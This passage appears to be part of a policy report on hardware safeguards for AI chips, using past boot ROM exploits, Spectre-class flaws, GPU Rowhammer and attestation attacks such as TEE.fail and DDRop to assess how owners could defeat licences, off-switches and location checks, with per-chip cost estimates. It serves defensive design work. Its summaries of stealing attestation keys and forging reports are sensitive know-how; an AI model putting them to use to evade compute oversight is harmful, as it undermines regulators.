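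In each case, the maker had launched a chip without the flaw before the flaw became public. NVIDIA's notice, reposted as G5 Cyber Security's *Security Notice*, dates the unaffected Tegra X2 to 2016. The A12 came out a year before checkm8, and the A14 more than five and a half years before usbliter8. The makers may have removed the flaws by accident in a redesign, without knowing about them.

Manufacturers also kept putting the older chips in new products. Nintendo launched the Switch with the Tegra X1 after the X2 was out. According to launch dates a reader posted under the MacRumors article, Apple released three more products with an A12 or A13 after October 2020, the last in March 2022. So a device's purchase date is a poor guide to whether it has the flaw. A regulator who had to find all the affected AI chips would need records of which version of the silicon is in each machine.

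People also still relied on the chips when the flaws were disclosed. In July 2026, a month after usbliter8 was disclosed, Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) still listed security fixes for the iPhone 11, which has an A13. AI chips with a new safeguard might take about four years to become widespread, as CNAS assumed for its security module. In that case, a flaw that surfaced as early as the Tegra one would appear during the rollout. If a flaw took as long to surface as either of Apple's, most of the world's AI computing might already depend on the faulty design.

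These are publication dates, and someone may have found each flaw earlier and kept it secret. The owner of a large stock of locked AI chips would have good reason to do so.

Three cases can't show how often boot ROMs fail, but Apple's record is discouraging. An exploit from 2010 worked on the A4 and earlier chips. With checkm8 and usbliter8, that makes ten generations in a row, from the A4 to the A13, with a public boot ROM exploit. The A14's clean record is only weak evidence that Apple has solved the problem, because that chip has been on sale for about six years and the flaw in the A12 took almost eight to become public.

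### Why phone users were mostly safe

Most phone users had little to fear from checkm8. Attackers could use it to install malware only in very limited circumstances, according to an interview quoted in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019). Researchers and hobbyists who wanted more control over their own phones gained the most. An AI safeguard has to hold against owners like these, who want to control their own chips.

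The need for physical access protects a phone user from everyone who doesn't have the phone, but it doesn't stop the owner of a data centre, who can reach every chip. If a technician on $60 an hour needs ten minutes per chip, the labour costs $10 per chip. That is the same figure as in the earlier example, where an attack on a shared flaw became almost free at scale. The need for physical access is still a useful barrier when the owner is cooperative.

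A restart removed what checkm8 had changed, so a user who suspected tampering could switch the phone off and on. But the owner of an AI chip could run a similar exploit again after every restart. If a server restarts once a month and the exploit takes ten minutes, the owner loses about 0.02% of the machine's time. Restarting the chips before an inspection could even help the owner avoid detection, because it would remove the altered software. An inspector would need evidence from before the restart, such as logs held elsewhere.

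Protecting user keys separately, as the iPhone does with its Secure Enclave, is more promising. An AI chip could keep its attestation key in a separate module that has its own secure boot and measures the main processor's software itself. A flaw in the main boot ROM would then not be enough to forge a report. This would protect safeguards that only report, such as location checks. It would not be enough to enforce an operating licence, because the Secure Enclave never stopped anyone from running unsigned software on the rest of the phone. A licence module has to control something the chip needs in order to compute.

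The separate module must also hold different secrets on each chip. Siemens put a separate security chip in its S7-1500 industrial controllers but loaded the same cryptographic material into every device. MITRE's *TID-220* cites research showing that an attacker could use the chip from one controller to make altered firmware that other controllers would accept.

Nintendo's power to ban consoles has no close equivalent for AI chips. Online play runs on Nintendo's servers, so the company can deny a console access regardless of the software on it, but a training run on smuggled chips doesn't need a server outside the building.

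### Dividing the code between ROM and later stages

A root of trust that can be changed has its own weaknesses. In May 2019, Cisco (2019) disclosed that an attacker with high-level access to the operating system on some of its products could rewrite the component responsible for secure boot. The attacker could then tamper with the boot check or damage the device so badly that it needed new hardware. Cisco could fix the flaw with a software update, and Apple could not do this for checkm8. But the attacker could also exploit Cisco's flaw through software, without touching the device.

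OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust that tries to avoid both problems. Google developed it with outside partners over seven years, and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the ROM does minimal setup, checks the signature of the next stage and runs it. That stage creates the attestation key and checks the owner's software, and the manufacturer can replace the stage with a newly signed version. The chip has room for two copies of the stage, and if the newer one fails its check, the ROM tries the other.

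The record supports keeping the ROM this small. In all three cases, attackers got in through functions for restoring a device over USB, not through a flaw in the mathematics of checking a signature. These functions have to accept data from outside before any secure software is running. If a designer leaves them out of the ROM, a device with damaged software may be impossible to restore, which is expensive when the device is an AI chip. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification* describes a compromise in which the manufacturer can turn off a similar loading mode with a one-time setting. Cisco's repair of the Tegra flaw had much the same effect, but only after the equipment was in customers' offices.

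OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching*, a proposal for building OpenTitan into larger chips, describes the base ROM as "guaranteed" to be free of bugs. That guarantee is best read as an aim. A small program is easier to check than a large one, but even a correct program can fail if the hardware under it is faulty, as the USB controller was in the A12. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, reports that the institute tested OpenTitan chips before deployment and that its evaluation led to several hardening measures for future versions.

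The proposal adds a second ROM for code that differs from one chip to another. Chips made with the most advanced processes may have no built-in flash memory, so they need some permanent code just to reach the external storage where the updatable software is. AI accelerators use such processes. Because this code is new for each chip, OpenTitan expects more mistakes in it and reserves fuse space for corrections. At each start-up, the corrections take effect as follows:

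1. The base ROM searches the fuses for the latest correction and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. If the check fails, it tries the previous correction.
2. It copies the correction into working memory.
3. It sets up redirections, so that when the processor reaches a faulty instruction it runs the replacement.
4. It confirms that the copy matches what it verified, then locks the redirections and starts the second ROM.

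The design must allow at least 32 corrections of up to 32 bytes each. A correction can also jump to code elsewhere if the replacement needs to be longer. Fuse space limits how many versions of these corrections the manufacturer can issue. Each version uses 644 bytes before it contains any new code: 4 for the header, 256 for the table of redirections, and 384 for a signature of the larger permitted type. Three versions with a kilobyte of new code each would take about 5 kilobytes of single-use fuses.

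OpenTitan expects manufacturers to use these corrections mainly in the factory and advises using them as little as possible in the field. The Tegra X1 is a good argument for still allowing them there. NVIDIA's factory correction closed the flaw in new consoles, which shows that the repair fitted into the available fuses. If consoles already sold had been able to accept a signed correction, willing owners could have installed it too, though unwilling owners would still have refused.

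The mechanism for patching a chip can itself be faulty. MITRE gives an example in CWE-1310, its entry on ROM code that can't be patched. A deliberately flawed chip design from a 2021 security contest had a fixed ROM, a patchable ROM and a switch to choose between them. Both settings of the switch selected the fixed ROM, so the chip would never have used a patch. The flaw could be fixed by changing one name in one line of the design file, but not after the chip was made.

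OpenTitan also gives guidelines for dividing the code. The base ROM should be the same on every chip. A vendor's own code should go into external flash unless it has to be in the second ROM, and even then it should be open for others to inspect. New security functions should be proven in the second ROM before they move to the base ROM. For an AI safeguard, these guidelines and the three failures suggest the following division.

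| Part of the safeguard | Where to put it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First signature check and its public keys | Base ROM, with spare keys | Anyone who could rewrite them could approve any code |
| Code for reaching external storage | Second ROM, with fuse space for corrections | It is new for each chip, so mistakes are more likely |
| Functions for rescuing a damaged chip | Second ROM, with a one-time setting to turn them off | They accept data from outside |
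| Attestation key | Separate module with its own secure boot | It should survive a flaw in the main boot ROM |
| Licence terms, location checks and report formats | Signed firmware | Rules and methods will change |

Spare keys offer limited protection against a leaked signing key. OpenTitan's ROM contains several public keys for the manufacturer, and the factory can mark any of them as invalid. If a signing key leaks, chips made afterwards can reject it without a new ROM, but this does not protect chips made before the leak became known.

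### The off-switch and the shared error

Petrie's embedded off-switch has thousands of security blocks and hardwired keys, so it puts much more into permanent silicon than this division would. But the blocks are simple, with no general-purpose software or rescue functions. Unlike the Secure Enclave, they also control operations the chip needs in order to compute.

A block could contain several hardwired keys and a fuse to disable each, as in OpenTitan. Later batches could then disable a stolen key without a new mask. But someone would have to set these fuses correctly in thousands of blocks, and using one setting for the whole chip would bring back the single point of failure that Petrie wants to avoid.

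His answer to the single point of failure is redundancy, which means an attacker has to defeat every circuit instead of just one. This is a strong defense against physical attacks. According to TechSpot, a boot ROM exploit for Microsoft's Xbox One, long considered unhackable, relied on interfering with the voltage. That would be much harder to do to thousands of separate circuits.

Redundancy helps little against a mistake that all the blocks share, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of defeating any one block physically, gets one attempt at each, and has to defeat all 10,000. The chance of success is 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the block's logic contains an error that lets it accept an invalid licence. Every block has the same logic, so the chance that such an error opens the whole chip is 1%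 whether the chip has one block or 10,000. In general, if *p* is the chance of defeating one of *N* blocks and *q* is the chance of a shared error, the chance that the chip fails is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>*N*</sup>, and adding blocks reduces only the second term.

The same problem can persist across chip generations. Apple changed its chips a great deal between the A5 and the A11, but the error remained, and one exploit, checkm8, worked on all seven generations.

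Petrie's further reply is to mix several kinds of block, so that "no single vulnerability would compromise the whole chip". That holds only for errors in the parts that differ, which are how a block generates its numbers and how it checks a licence. In the high-level design, every block manages its usage allowance by the same rules, so an error in those rules would be in every block. Petrie also suggests making several physical layouts from the same logic, which would not remove a logical error.

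Suppose each kind of block has a 1% chance of an exploitable error in its own part, and there is a 0.5% chance of one in the part that all kinds share. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for such blocks. A chip with one kind of block then has about a 1.5% chance of being exploitable. With four kinds, an attacker needs either the shared error or an error in each of the four, so the chance falls to just over 0.5%. If all the errors were independent, the chance with four kinds would be about 1 in 20 million. The benefit therefore depends on how much the kinds have in common, and a designer who wants more of it should have separate teams design the allowance logic too.

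Apple's chips offer some evidence that a separate layer of protection can contain an error. On the A14, the correct memory-protection setting makes the USB fault unexploitable, according to Paradigm Shift. The A13 had an extra defence against tampering with memory, which made the exploit harder to build but did not prevent it. An extra layer is therefore worth having, but a designer can't assume it will be enough.

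A shared error could also stop chips that have valid licences. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could do this, and expects the usual circuit design checks to deal with it. This is reasonable for ordinary manufacturing defects, since the factory can test each chip before it ships. Failures after shipping are harder to manage with so many blocks. If one block in a million failed each year and a single failure was enough to spoil the chip's results, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of failing in a year. Using several kinds of block makes the chip harder to unlock but adds designs that could wrongly stop it.

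The authorising body's options for dealing with a shared error would depend on the kind of failure it caused. If the allowance ran down twice as fast as intended, the body could issue licences twice as often. If every block began to reject valid licences, the chips would stop and no update could restart them. If the blocks accepted invalid licences, anyone who knew how to exploit the error could use the chips, and the body would have to replace them or rely on other safeguards.

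One such safeguard is the firmware licence that Petrie proposed earlier. A chip could have both the licence and the blocks, and run only if both checks pass. The blocks would still resist a physical attack that defeated the firmware. If the blocks had a logical error, the manufacturer could still correct and tighten the firmware check, though a hostile owner would then need to defeat only that check, which is the weaker of the two. A second check would also add another way for a licensed chip to stop by mistake, but the manufacturer can fix a mistake in firmware.

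## Allowing for design flaws that can only be contained at a cost in speed

The boot ROM flaws were mistakes in code or settings that chipmakers could correct in their next chip. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in processors that were working as their designers intended.

### How a correct processor leaked

Both flaws exploit speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work and the program still gets the right answer, but any data that work brought into the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, stays there. Data in the cache is quicker to reach, so another program can measure differences in access time and infer what the discarded work read. The rules for these processors covered a program's results but not its timing, so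 the chips leaked data without breaking the rules. Xiong and Szefer's *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks and Their Mitigations* traces such leaks to fundamental features that make modern processors fast.

Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. For speed, operating systems kept that memory within each program's address space and relied on the processor to block access. Affected processors did block it, but they fetched the data speculatively before finishing the permission check. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018) describes how the repair removed the kernel's memory from the program's address space, so that there was nothing to fetch. The processor then has to switch between two memory maps every time a program calls the kernel. Later processors check permission in time and don't need the separation.

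Spectre is harder to remove because the processor doesn't skip any check. The processor predicts a program's next step from what happened before, and an attacker's program can influence those predictions. The victim program then speculatively runs steps it would never otherwise take, on data it is allowed to read. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) introduced the flaw and demonstrated it by reading the entire memory of a victim program. It also showed that JavaScript on a web page could get past the barriers that browsers put around it. A modern processor contains several predictors, and each may be open to such influence. A chip that never speculated would be immune. The defence that comes closest to this makes the processor finish each step before starting the next, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) singles it out for its huge loss of speed.

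### Eight years of new variants

In *Defeating Transient Execution Attacks by Limiting Secret Reachability*, Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues trace how one line of Spectre defences failed on AMD processors. The original defence rewrote certain jumps in a program so that the processor could not predict them in the usual way. The Retbleed attack defeated it, and AMD introduced a replacement. The Inception attack defeated the replacement, and AMD introduced a third defence, Safe RET. In August 2026, two MIT researchers, including Trujillo, got past Safe RET too.

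*Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reported that the MIT work also bypassed an Intel protection, and that AMD issued a fix while Intel chose to pay the researchers a bounty. *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that AMD's bulletin lists four generations of its processors as affected. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

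| Made public | Flaw | Processors affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Meltdown | Mainly Intel | Operating-system update, then new silicon |
| January 2018 | Spectre | Intel, AMD, Arm | Software and microcode |
| July 2022 | Retbleed | Intel, AMD | Software |
| August 2023 | Inception | AMD | Software and microcode |
| August 2023 | Downfall | Intel | Microcode, then new silicon |
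| March 2024 | GoFetch | Apple M1 to M3 | Changes to encryption software |
| August 2026 | Bypass of Spectre defences | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 4, Intel | Linux update for AMD |
| August 2026 | Spectre on RISC-V | SiFive P550, T-Head C910 and C920 | Some Linux updates |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Intel, AMD, Arm | Updates to Linux and to Oracle's software |

Downfall and GoFetch are related to Spectre but exploit different shortcuts. GoFetch exploits a part of Apple's chips that predicts which data a program will need and fetches it early.

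RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company can use to design a processor. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported that the tested chips were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants and that defences for other processors do not carry over directly. A new design can therefore have the same flaw as older processors but lack the defences developed for them over the years.

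Branch Target Reuse, a new Spectre v2 variant, affects software that generates code while it runs, such as browsers and parts of Linux. It is present in Intel, AMD and Arm processors (Kovacs, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, 2026). *Branch Target Reuse* (VUSec, 2026) reports that the hardware vendors acknowledged the problem but said software should deal with it, using controls the processors already have. VUSec's demonstration on Linux leaked only 8 bytes per second, but at that rate an attacker who had located a typical 32-byte cryptographic key could read it in four seconds.

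Defences keep failing even though designers have learned from each round. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes this to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and efficiency, and optimistic or unclear assumptions about the attacker. Trujillo and colleagues add that most defences are specific to one attack and one processor design. Safe RET, for instance, assumes that the predictor behaves in a particular way.

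Vendors kept the risk from Spectre and Meltdown low for most users, but many users lost speed as a result. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, part of a wider argument against building controls into chips, overstates the success of the response when it says that governments and industry acted "with speed and unity to eliminate the risk". The response was certainly fast, and NVIDIA had patches for its own products about a week after the disclosure, according to Fortune's *Nvidia Now Has a Software Patch for the Spectre Chip Flaw* (2018). "Eliminate" is fair for Meltdown on newer processors but wrong for Spectre, which researchers were still using to read protected memory in September 2026. The industry was not united the month before, either, when AMD patched its processors and Intel paid a bounty.

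### What the mitigations cost

The measured loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of a machine's speed on some tasks. Each percentage in the table is the overhead compared with the same machine without the mitigations.

| Workload | Processor | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening network connections | Intel Xeon E5-2683 v3 | 15% | Prout and colleagues |
| Writing to a local disk one byte at a time | Intel Xeon E5-2683 v3 | 50% | Prout and colleagues |
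| Image processing in parallel MATLAB | Intel Xeon E5-2683 v3 | 21% | Prout and colleagues |
| Training a small image classifier in TensorFlow | Intel Xeon E5-2683 v3 | 16% | Prout and colleagues |
| nginx and Apache web servers | AMD EPYC 9124 | 38.6% and 36.7% | Trujillo and colleagues |
| redis and memcached data stores | AMD EPYC 9124 | 31.4% and 26.9% | Trujillo and colleagues |
| LEBench, a test of Linux kernel operations | AMD EPYC 9124 | 114.1% | Trujillo and colleagues |

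Prout and colleagues chose the network and disk tests to show the worst case. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) found that ordinary scientific programs slowed less, by 2–3% on one machine and by 5–11% when spread over several, although a few specific functions slowed by as much as 74%.

How much a mitigation slows a program depends largely on how often the program crosses a security boundary. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, explains that most mitigations do extra work at each crossing, for example when a program asks the kernel to read a file. If a program normally makes *r* crossings per second and each one takes an extra *c* seconds, its running time grows by a fraction *rc*. If each crossing takes an extra microsecond, a program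 that makes 1,000 crossings a second slows by 0.1%, and one that makes 200,000 slows by 20%. Behrens found no significant overhead for a few intensive calculations that stayed within a single process.

The MATLAB and TensorFlow results don't fit this pattern. Both programs make few requests to the kernel, and nearly all of their slowdown came from the new microcode rather than the changes to Linux. When Prout and colleagues switched off every software mitigation but kept the microcode, the programs were still 19% and 15% slower.

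The slowdown from mitigations also changes over time. Behrens measured successive generations of processors and found that the overhead on LEBench had fallen from over 30% to under 3%, because newer chips no longer needed the mitigations that slowed them most. Overhead for JavaScript in the Firefox browser stayed at about 20%, since even the newest chips were still vulnerable to the attacks behind it. After the Inception attack later appeared, AMD adopted Safe RET, which makes the processor mispredict every return from a function in the kernel. On LEBench, Trujillo and colleagues measured almost ten times as many mispredictions with the default mitigations as with their own defence. The two LEBench results come from different processors and methods, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how much Safe RET slowed the chips. But they show that an improvement on one generation of chips may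 not carry over to the next.

Better software can recover some of the lost speed. The defence by Trujillo and colleagues reduced the average overhead for the four server programs from 33.4% to 25.8%, and the overhead on LEBench from 114.1% to 75.9%. It is also designed to work whichever predictor an attacker exploits, so it might need replacing less often. However, it is a prototype, and its developers, two of whom work at AMD, tested it themselves.

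Partial fixes that slow the chip less are a poor alternative. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) reviews five years of countermeasures and describes software-only ones as prohibitively slow and inconsistently effective. One had a reported performance overhead of 36% and covered only one variant.

### Who chose to pay

Chip makers supplied the microcode, and operating-system developers decided which mitigations to turn on by default. Owners could then overrule some of those defaults. Linux has a single start-up setting, "mitigations=off", that disables the software mitigations, and Trujillo and colleagues used it for their baseline. Other protections are off unless the owner asks for them. VUSec mentions an optional Linux setting that hardens one of the components affected by Branch Target Reuse, and it is off by default. (The researchers got past it anyway.)

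None of these studies counted how many owners switched mitigations off, but they suggest why some might. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* judged the default software mitigations probably sufficient for most users, because those users faced little risk. Prout and colleagues described owners who might reasonably want no mitigations, such as those with a closed system, no internet connection and a dedicated group of users. Even these owners might have to accept the slower microcode if it came in the same update as a fix for something else.

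A cloud provider has a good reason to accept the slowdown from a mitigation, because it rents the same machine to customers who don't trust one another. A company that trains AI models on its own cluster may have no such customers. If a government safeguard is the only thing on the machine that needs protection from the company's code, the mitigation slows the machine without benefiting the company.

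### GPU memory and the price of error correction

NVIDIA's Spectre patches covered driver software, which runs on the host computer's processor. GPUs have hardware flaws of their own, and the best documented are in their memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows packed so closely that heavy activity in one row can disturb its neighbours and flip some of their bits. Engineers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

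In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause such errors on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested. Flipping a single bit could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on the model. They told NVIDIA in January 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed the problem.

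NVIDIA mainly recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in each small block of memory and detect two, but three or more can pass unnoticed. This was enough at first, because the errors were rare. Three further attacks made public in 2026, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, could take over the host computer, but ECC still stopped all three.

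ECC did not stop the next attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four workstation models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the attack flipped between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. Some blocks had two wrong bits and two blocks had three, which is more than ECC can correct. With ECC on, the researchers could still crash the A6000 about once an hour and gain full control of the host computer. Each crash could take a cloud provider about 0.3 hours to repair, which would put the machine out of service 22.7% of the time. The researchers told NVIDIA in April 2026 and, at its request, kept their findings private until 25 August.

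ECC uses 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and can slow the card by up to 10%. Here too, someone other than the chip maker often decides whether to use it. Amazon's and Google's cloud customers can switch ECC off, according to the GPUHammer paper. The GPUThor team rented its other three GPU models from a provider that gave no option to switch ECC on.

These results apply to workstation cards. The team found no flipped bits on the other cards it tested, including cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre chips such as the H100. That is reassuring, because AI safeguards would mainly cover those chips. But the number of errors the team could cause on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold between the 2025 and 2026 papers, so a negative result from one round of tests is weak evidence about the next. Lin and colleagues say stronger error correction and memory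 that counts how often each row is used would help, but both would have to be built into new hardware.

### Safeguards that share hardware with the workload

Attacks like Spectre and Meltdown work only when two parties who don't trust each other run code on the same processor, as Behrens points out. That condition always holds when a safeguard shares a processor with the owner's programs, because the owner can run any code there at any time. Enclaves are meant to work in these conditions, but they share predictors with the code outside them. In 2018, Foreshadow used speculative execution to break Intel's enclaves. *CCX* (2026), a design for running enclave programs on Arm processors, warns that most modern hardware countermeasures have proved insufficient over time.

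The damage depends on what the safeguard keeps in the shared hardware. Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read data but not change it, so they threaten an attestation key or the key for a location check. They would be of little use against Petrie's off-switch blocks, which check signatures and contain only public keys. Rowhammer changes data, so it threatens anything the safeguard keeps in the workload's memory, including a usage allowance or a list of rules. A designer should keep both secrets and records out of shared memory.

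If a designer shares the hardware anyway and someone finds a flaw, the mitigation reduces computing capacity. A program that takes a fraction *s* longer to run does 1/(1 + *s*) as much work in the same time. With the 16% slowdown measured for TensorFlow, a machine would lose about 14% of its capacity. That test ran on an ordinary processor rather than a GPU, so the figure is only an illustration. To make up for even a 10% loss, an owner of 100,000 chips would need about 11,100 more, at a cost of $333 million if each chip costs $30,000, as in the earlier examples.

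The owner would have good reason to refuse such an update, and on an ordinary server could do so by changing a setting. A module like the one CNAS proposes could enforce the update, but the mitigation would have to be in signed firmware that the owner couldn't change, and attestation reports would have to show that it was on. The regulator would also face a difficult choice, because a strict policy would slow down every honest owner to stop a few dishonest ones.

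Separate hardware avoids most of this. The safeguard would have its own small processor, memory and key storage on the chip or beside it, and the owner's programs would never run there. Its processor would have little work to do, so it could do without speculative execution. A simple RISC-V core would suit this. OpenTitan uses a small one that runs instructions in order, unlike the fast chips in the August 2026 study, which run them out of order.

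Separate hardware takes up chip area, and the designer knows how much before production. Petrie's ten thousand blocks would need about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. A module with its own processor could need more or less, but the same figure is useful for comparison. Let *a* be the share of capacity that the owner gives up for separate hardware, *m* the share that a mitigation would take if the hardware were shared, and *p* the chance that such a mitigation becomes necessary during the chip's life. Separate hardware takes less capacity on average if *a* < *pm*. If *a* is 0.5% and *m* is 10%, this is true whenever *p* is above 5%. After eight years of new Spectre variants, 5% looks like a low estimate for any fast processor that both handles a secret and runs the owner's code. The comparison also leaves out the harm that a leaked key could do before the mitigation arrived.

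Some sharing is hard to avoid, because a module that reports on a training run has to get its information from the chip that does the training. If the owner can alter that information in shared memory, the module will sign a false report. The interlock version of flexHEG reduces this problem by passing all the accelerator's data through the guarantee processor, but that could slow the accelerator even when nobody has found a flaw.

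Safeguards in firmware or enclaves on existing chips will have to share more hardware than this. They suit cooperative owners, who will probably accept some loss of speed. For these chips, a specification can at least set the largest slowdown that owners must accept without compensation, and name who decides when a mitigation becomes compulsory. For new chips, it can also require a way to turn off individual speed features. Apple's M3, for example, lets encryption software turn off the feature that GoFetch exploits while handling a key and leave it on for everything else.

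## Deciding how far to trust what a chip reports about itself

Location checks and reports on training runs both depend on attestation. A regulator who can't see inside a data centre receives a signed statement from a chip and has to decide whether to believe it. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly stolen the keys that sign these statements or found other ways to get false ones accepted. Chip makers have declined to fix several of these weaknesses.

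### What a signed report proves

A regulator can check a report from a chip it has never handled because the manufacturer vouches for the chip's key:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a random secret into the chip's fuses and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it derives a private signing key from the secret. In some designs, a fingerprint of the first firmware goes into the calculation too, so altered firmware ends up with a different key.
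3. The verifier sends the chip a number that it has never used before. The chip signs this number together with the measurements of its software.
4. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked it. It then checks the signature, the number and the measurements.

NVIDIA offers online services for most of the fourth step. One checks reports, another supplies the expected measurements, and a third shows whether a certificate is still valid. A verifier who uses all three relies almost entirely on NVIDIA. A government that distrusted the company could run the checks itself, but it would still need NVIDIA's certificate to know that the chip was genuine.

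A valid signature proves that someone with the chip's private key signed the measurements and the verifier's fresh number. To conclude that the measurements are true, the verifier must also assume that the key exists only inside the chip and that the chip measured its software correctly. If the owner gets a copy of the key, the first assumption fails, and the owner can sign any measurements. The fresh number stops the owner from reusing an old report, but not from signing a new one with the copied key.

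A forged report looks the same as a true one. In one demonstration, researchers filled a forged report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, describes the demonstration in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The damage from one stolen key depends on what the verifier does with the report. Suppose a hospital sends patient records to any machine that can prove it has a working enclave. A key from any one machine is then enough to steal the records. But if a regulator keeps a list of chips and expects a separate report from each, a stolen key lets the owner lie about only one of them. An owner who wanted to misreport the work of 1,000 chips would need 1,000 keys. The regulator might also notice if the same chip seemed to be in two places.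 The regulator's approach works only if every report identifies the chip that signed it.

### The attacks from 2018 to 2025

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents.

Foreshadow, published in August 2018, used software alone to steal an attestation key from Intel's SGX. Intel had made SGX reports anonymous to protect users' privacy, so a report showed that it came from a genuine chip in a large group, but not which one. One stolen key could sign forgeries that nobody could trace to a particular chip. Intel released new microcode and later changed the silicon. Anonymous reports would be a poor choice for an AI safeguard, because a regulator needs to know which chip is reporting and which key to stop trusting.

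Three attacks from the autumn of 2025 required physical access to the server. Battering RAM cost about $50, according to The Hacker News, and affected both Intel and AMD. WireTap cost less than $1,000, SecurityWeek reported, and extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted. On Intel hardware, both of these attacks were specific to third-generation Xeon server processors, which use DDR4, an older type of memory.

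The TEE.fail attack extended the problem to current servers with DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, put the cost at under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in earlier research on such attacks. They stole attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and, on AMD's Zen 5 processors, extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of the attack outside research when it became public.

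Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to how Intel redesigned its memory encryption for servers. SGX on personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted simpler encryption and dropped the earlier protection against altered or out-of-date data. Intel told the researchers that new microcode can't change the encryption engine, so the flaw can't be patched.

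TEE.fail costs little per machine. According to the Ritual engineer, it takes about 15 minutes, or $15 of labour at the $60 an hour assumed earlier. For 1,000 servers, labour would cost $15,000 and equipment up to $1,000, or about $16 per server. That is $2 per GPU if each server holds eight. A safeguard that relied on the processor's enclave would therefore miss the earlier target of about $98,000 per chip by a factor of almost 50,000.

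### What TEE.fail did to NVIDIA's attestation

NVIDIA's GPUs have their own keys and sign their own reports, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a GPU's protected mode requires a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP. The software that communicates with the GPU runs in a protected virtual machine on that processor, and the customer's programs start only after the GPU has passed attestation. Intel offers a service that checks the virtual machine and the GPUs together (Intel, 2026).

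A stolen Intel key let the TEE.fail team forge the processor's half of the evidence. For the other half, they presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads without protection while the checks still passed. They didn't need to steal a key from a GPU, and they don't report stealing one.

This leaves some hope for safeguards that use only the GPU's own key. No one has published a theft of that key, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's protected mode, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Outside researchers have therefore had less opportunity to find its flaws.

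A true report can also mislead a verifier that credits it to the wrong machine. This problem affects attested TLS, in which a client checks an enclave's attestation while setting up an encrypted connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server's evidence while diverting the client's data to a compromised server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately. A safeguard specification should therefore require evidence that the chip that signed the report also did the work.

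### The attacks of 2026

The problem got worse in 2026, when *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used the missing protection against out-of-date data to interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also lists the server version of SGX as affected. DDRop requires physical access, but it is harder to notice than earlier attacks on DDR5 memory because it doesn't slow the memory down.

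Two other attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP used only software and required no physical access. Fabricked let a malicious cloud host read the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. *Mior* (2026), from the same research project, presents an attack with much the same results. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered both Mior and Skyfall, which exposes protected data but is not reported to forge attestations.

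| Attack | Made public | Products affected | Access and published cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Intel SGX | Software | Stolen attestation key |
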